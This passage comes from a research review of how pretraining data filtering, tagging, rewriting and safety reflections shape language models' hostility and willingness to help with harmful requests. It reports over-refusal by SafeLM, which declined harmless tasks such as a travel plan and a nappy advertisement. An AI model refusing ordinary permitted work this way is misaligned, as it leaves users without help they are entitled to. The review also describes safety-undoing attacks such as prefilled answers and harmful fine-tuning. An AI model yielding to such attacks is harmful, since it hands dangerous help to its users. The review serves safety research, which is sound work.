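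Most companies reveal much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. Developers trained the earliest models, such as BERT, on text from sources that researchers trusted, without checking it for harmful content. After researchers criticized web data around 2021, some developers published their filters and results. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's report on its Gemma models has a short paragraph on filtering, which mentions heuristics and classifiers for "harmful or low-quality content". For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any strategy for removing harmful text.

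*Deep Ignorance* makes the same complaint about the leading companies. Several had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company filters insults or only pornography and weapons manuals, so they can't connect its filtering to how its models behave.

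### Why knowledge is easier to filter out than hostility

Filtering works best when a model needs specific documents to learn something. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, largely failed to learn dangerous biology, even from later fine-tuning. The paper also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Both methods worked about equally well at first. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly brought the dangerous knowledge back in the circuit-broken models, where it had only been masked, but not in the filtered models, which had never learned it.

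The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find the information that filtering removed from its training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed knowledge more precisely. They aimed to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Deleting whole documents discards too much, because one paragraph about treating wounds can remove an entire history of a war. It can also miss short passages that models learn from. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

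Their method has three steps:

- A small classifier reads the text in both directions and estimates whether each token is medical. It needs the context because "virus", for example, may refer to a computer virus.
- During pretraining, the model gets no penalty for failing to predict the medical tokens, so it doesn't learn to produce them.
- In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

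The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with the stricter version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. This filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, while its results outside biology and medicine hardly changed. Deleting whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

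After the same training to refuse medical questions, the model with the stricter token filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite knowing little about medicine, and still answered other questions. This seems to contradict the finding that filtered models recognise toxicity less well. Rathi and Radford explain that a model without medical knowledge only has to notice that a question contains unfamiliar words. The filtered model was worse at telling branches of medicine apart, but it did not need to do this to refuse.

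Filtering toxic passages out of the training text leaves in nearly all the words that hostile people use. For example, "You people always have an excuse" contains no word that a filter could reasonably remove, and whether it is hostile depends on who says it to whom. A model trained on the filtered text can still write such a sentence, but it has had fewer examples from which to learn when the sentence is an attack, and a safe assistant needs to recognize that.

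The evidence so far fits this explanation. *Deep Ignorance* tried retraining models from *Safety Pretraining* for harmful behaviour, including some that had been trained only on text rated safe. These filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford still expect their results to extend to filtering for character traits, but they did not test this, and their account of why medical text is easy to recognise gives a reason to doubt it.

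### When filtering hostile text is worth the cost

The case for filtering is strongest when people use a base model with few or no added safeguards. Someone who uses a base model to continue stories gets no protection from post-training, so the results of Longpre and colleagues apply almost directly. Halving the number of prompts that lead to toxic output would matter a great deal in an application for children.

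Another argument for filtering is that anyone can retrain an open model, and even harmless fine-tuning can undo some safety training, as happened when researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca. If a model then drifts back towards its base behaviour, filtering the pretraining data should make that behaviour less unpleasant. Small developers may also lack the money for thorough post-training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on little text about AI kept a small advantage after a modest amount of SFT and DPO, so the effect of a filter can survive post-training.

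The main objection to filtering is that it does little to stop someone who wants a hostile model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting good data would be a serious obstacle for an attacker, and cites a cost of more than $200,000 for a collection of datasets and tests that includes the biology material its researchers used. Hostile posts, by contrast, are free, and Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an existing model on them. About 2,000 answers with added swearwords were enough to make a small Llama model rude.

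Weak post-training may not be a reason to filter either. In the 4chan experiment, general-purpose DPO worked far better on the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan. The models were small, but this is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against filtering. Accidental drift after harmless fine-tuning remains the best argument for filtering open models. To test it, researchers would have to fine-tune filtered and unfiltered models on the same harmless data and count hostile replies.

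The drawbacks of filtering are better established than the benefits. In the C4 experiment, the filters that clearly reduced toxic output removed between 14% and 39% of the data, and commonly used word lists and classifiers remove a disproportionate share of text from some groups. For an assistant that will go through thorough post-training, the drawbacks of heavily filtering hostile text across the whole corpus therefore seem to outweigh the benefits. Filtering seems worthwhile for technical hazards, because the knowledge is concentrated in a small set of documents and removing them leaves a lasting gap in what the model knows.

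A developer who still wants to filter hostility could concentrate on the end of base-model training, where each token seems to have the most influence. Removing 24% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, the share that filtering at a threshold of 0.5 removed from C4, would discard about 1.4 trillion tokens. The same share of its midtraining data would be 24 billion tokens, which the developer could more easily replace with civil text. No one has yet shown that this would work for hostility, since Longpre and colleagues filtered the whole corpus at once.

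## Labelling, rewriting and answering hostile text instead of removing it

Developers can also leave hostile text in the corpus and change what a model learns from it. Suppose someone comments under a news story: "Only a moron would vote for this bus lane. You people ruin everything." A filter would delete the comment. The table shows three alternatives.

| Treatment | What the model reads in training |
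|---|---|
| Tag | This is a toxic post. Post: Only a moron would vote for this bus lane. You people ruin everything. |
| Rewrite | I think the bus lane is a mistake, and I'm tired of seeing plans like this approved. |
| Answer | Only a moron would vote for this bus lane. You people ruin everything. *The writer may have a fair objection to the bus lane, but I think it is wrong to insult everyone who supports it.* |

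The model still learns how people write insults from the tagged or answered version, but the rewritten version teaches it only that someone opposes a bus lane. Rewriting every hostile comment could therefore weaken the model's ability to recognise hostility, much as filtering can.

### Tagging

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested a kind of tagging called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence of their training text with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text. After training, they started its output with the "good" marker to get clean text. Earlier work, including the CTRL model that Gehman and colleagues tested, had labelled whole documents, but labelling sentences worked substantially better.

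An ordinary model has to average over both kinds of text:

P(insult) = P(good) × P(insult | good) + P(bad) × P(insult | bad)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of sentences are bad, and that an insult comes next in 40% of bad contexts and 0.1% of good ones. Without markers, the model gives an insult a probability of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. The probability is 0.1% after the "good" marker and 40% after the "bad" marker. Tagging therefore masks hostility by design, since the model can still produce insults and the marker determines whether it does.

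The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Their unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also filtered out the most toxic documents and trained a model on the rest, repeating them to reach the same number of tokens. Conditional training gave lower toxicity than filtering. It also kept the model's predictions closer to those of GPT-3, and the researchers used this closeness as a rough measure of ability.

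Adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training produced more toxic models than using them throughout. In a further test, another language model wrote provocative prompts over ten rounds, building on those that had worked best. The conditionally trained model stayed much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising in the tenth round.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) wrote their tags in plain language. Their MEDA method starts a passage with a score such as "toxicity: 0.5", and their INST method starts it with a description or instruction like the one in the bus-lane example. They used Perspective to score passages of 2,000 tokens, then tagged most of those that scored at least 0.5 or below 0.1. Under INST, about two thirds of passages had no tag.

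The researchers tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, with a tag for non-toxic text before each prompt. Averaged over four training set-ups, INST lowered the toxicity probability by 61% and MEDA by 54%, relative to ordinary pretraining. Filtering lowered it by 17%, even though the researchers had replaced the removed passages with clean ones so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST lowered it by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%.

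Nearly all of this benefit depended on the tag being in the prompt. Without it, INST's reduction fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the tag where users can't remove it, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out or ask for toxic text instead. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their tags can increase toxicity as well as reduce it.

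Tagging also carries over the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective scores harmless posts in African American English as toxic, the posts stay in the corpus, but the model learns to associate the dialect with the toxic tag. Asking for non-toxic text could then steer the model away from the dialect.

### Rewriting

Maini and colleagues combined rewriting with several other treatments. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite mildly and moderately unsafe web documents so that they explained the harm. One page showed a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, followed by an invitation to post comments. The model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

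For the worst documents, a model instead wrote dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal that explains why. It then turned those dialogues into articles on the same moral points, which the researchers call moral education. The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random places in unsafe text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

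The table shows compliance rates after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The first two rows are the models from the earlier comparison, and each later row adds a treatment to the one above.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 20.0% |
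| With warning markers | about 8% |

Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so a test at that stage would have missed these differences. Rewriting alone lowered the rate by only five points compared with ordinary web data. The larger gains came from explicit refusals, moral explanations and markers, none of which a rewrite of the bus-lane comment would supply. The experiment had no control with an equal amount of synthetic text on neutral subjects, so some of the gain may come from the extra text itself.

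The markers had to be added during pretraining. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction training, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%.

In their follow-up on timing, Sam and colleagues trained every model on 600 billion tokens and started the treatments at the beginning, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. Models with a later start read only safe text until the treatments began. Starting after 20% worked best under ordinary sampling, but SafeBeam worked best when the treatments started at the beginning. Probes also separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly in models treated early, especially when the data included warning markers. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs the model to associate the marker strongly with harmful text, and that longer training with the marker can build this association.

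An earlier start also meant training on more rewritten text, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

Neither study measured hostility, but Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Detoxification for LLM*, using a collection of hate speech as their source. They instructed a language model to rewrite each statement to remove the toxicity but keep as much of the meaning as possible. They also ran a smaller model alongside it, which they had trained on the hate speech. When the smaller model gave a word a much higher probability than the main model did, the system made that word less likely. The more the two models' predictions differed, the more words the system suppressed and the more strongly it suppressed them.

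The system produced several versions of each statement and chose the one with the highest value of

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose one version has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.6, and another has 0.3 and 0.9. With λ at 0.5, the second wins by 0.80 to 0.775, although it is six times as toxic. With λ at 0.7, the first wins by 0.845 to 0.76. A developer therefore has to decide how much of a hostile statement's meaning is worth keeping. For many insults, little would remain without the hostility.

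The researchers then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.42 to 0.18, a large drop. But GPT-2 XL had already learned from ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained only on rewritten text from the start. It resembles the further training on clean documents that Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2. Detoxify helped choose the rewrites and also scored the models, so any hostility it misses could have gone undetected at both stages.

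### Answering

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour even from safe text. To test this, they invented a world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful act is to tell someone which drug causes a dangerous effect. A model that has read that drug B leads to heart failure may be able to name drug B when asked what causes heart failure, even if no training text gave the effect before the drug.

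They trained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens describing this world. They then attacked the finished models either by writing the first word of the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

| Treatment of the training text | Harmful answers after a supplied first word | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% |
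| Filtering plus safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell to 54%, compared with 75% for the model with reflections. The argument probably applies to insults too, although the experiment was about inferring facts.

A safety reflection is a short verdict on the text just before it. In the main experiment, the researchers split educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier added "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The researchers put an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict, so the model also learned to stop there.

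They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 9.89% of harmful prompts and the model with reflections completed 2.92%. A variant that added a short hint about what the next passage would say completed 1.01%. Some of the reduction may come from the model stopping as soon as it classifies its own text as unsafe. That would still be useful, although a reader might see part of an insult before the model stops.

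Post-training had to continue the habit. The next table shows how often the finished models gave harmful help when the researchers wrote the first 20 characters of a compliant answer for them.

| Where the reflections appeared | Harmful help |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining gave no protection after ordinary post-training, and most of the improvement came from reflections in post-training. Adding them to pretraining as well improved the result further, probably because the pretraining reflections covered a much wider range of text. With reflections in both stages, the model also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when reflections appeared only in post-training. Answering hostile text has an advantage here over filtering it out, which tends to weaken recognition.

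Protection against later fine-tuning depended on whether the developer controlled that fine-tuning. After training on school mathematics, the model gave almost no harmful help if the developer mixed in about 30 of the original post-training examples and made each answer begin with a reflection. Without these two measures, the rate of harmful help was 20.75%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was 7% with both measures and 79.5% without them. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore presents the method as a defence for closed services and calls protecting open models an unsolved problem.

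*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses fuller answers, in the form of first-person comments on what a document said. A language model wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens and cited a written set of values. The researchers added them to every document that a classifier rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents in total. Before each comment, they put the marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies, so that post-training would connect the assistant to the character speaking in the comments.

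The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the ordinary model. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining gave no such benefit, though it did make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a smaller version of the experiment, the advantage on dilemmas was only about two points, so the benefit may grow with scale.

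When smaller models were trained with neutral summaries in place of the comments, they followed the written values hardly better than the ordinary model, so extra well-written text doesn't explain the improvement. The benefit mostly disappeared when the model read the harmful documents as context for the comments but did not learn to predict the documents themselves. Learning to predict both the harmful documents and the comments seems to work better than learning to predict the comments alone.

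The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models with comments throughout kept their lead on values and dilemmas, but compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training kept compliance at about 2%.

These results are preliminary. The models were fairly small and trained without reinforcement learning, and the tests of values measured the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers, not how they acted. The improvement on dilemmas also depended on post-training examples written in the same style as the comments.

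### How the methods compare

The studies differ in what they measured and in how fairly they compared their method with filtering.

| Study | Main behaviour measured | Comparison with plain filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Hostility | Same number of tokens |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Hostility | Same number of passages |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful requests | Model trained on the safest documents |
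| Sam and colleagues | Harmful requests | Safe text only, same number of tokens |
| Shao and colleagues | Hostility | None |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | Harmful requests | Only in the invented world, with about the same number of tokens |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Values and harmful requests | Same documents in the same order, with no learning from the harmful ones |

Training on equal numbers of tokens or passages takes roughly equal computing power, leaving aside data preparation. In comparisons matched this way, tagging reduced hostility clearly more than filtering did, as long as the tag was in the prompt. Rewriting produced a similar relative drop in GPT-2 XL, but it was tested with different prompts and a different classifier, so tagging and rewriting can't be ranked.

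None of the three studies of hostility trained its models further on unrelated material and then measured hostility again. The other four studies did test the effects of further training, but they mostly measured whether models helped with dangerous requests. So nobody has shown that any of these methods durably reduces hostility, and the evidence for answering hostile text is all indirect.

The main complaint about SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, is over-refusal, meaning that it refuses harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on one test of harmless requests that sound harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM was helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 96% for the model with reflections. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the ground that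 this was culturally inappropriate, and refused to help advertise nappies.

The rewritten text may not be the reason SafeLM refuses so many harmless prompts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, SafeLM refused 33.2% of them, but the rate fell to 17.3% when the researchers applied their own post-training to its base model, close to the 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models. SafeLM also complied with more harmful requests after this change, so some of its safety had come from its general tendency to refuse.

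None of the three approaches has been shown to reduce general ability much. Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on language tests, and reflections lowered the average score across six benchmarks by less than a point. In Sam and colleagues' study, the model trained with rewritten documents from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6% for the model trained only on safe text. Rewriting may therefore preserve facts that filtering removes.

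Tagging takes the least computation of these methods, because a small classifier only has to process the corpus once. Google later got good results for toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the data for PaLM 2. Rewriting takes much more computation. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters. That took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining their own model on 600 billion tokens, by the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token of training. The fraction would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

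The amount of computing needed to answer hostile text depends on how much of the corpus gets an answer. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added only 0.55% to the training text, although a fairly large model had to write them. *Beyond Safe Data* took about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 processors to process 100 billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need about 190,000 hours. *Beyond Safe Data* suggests that larger models might need reflections only in a later part of pretraining, which would reduce the computing time, but it does not test this.
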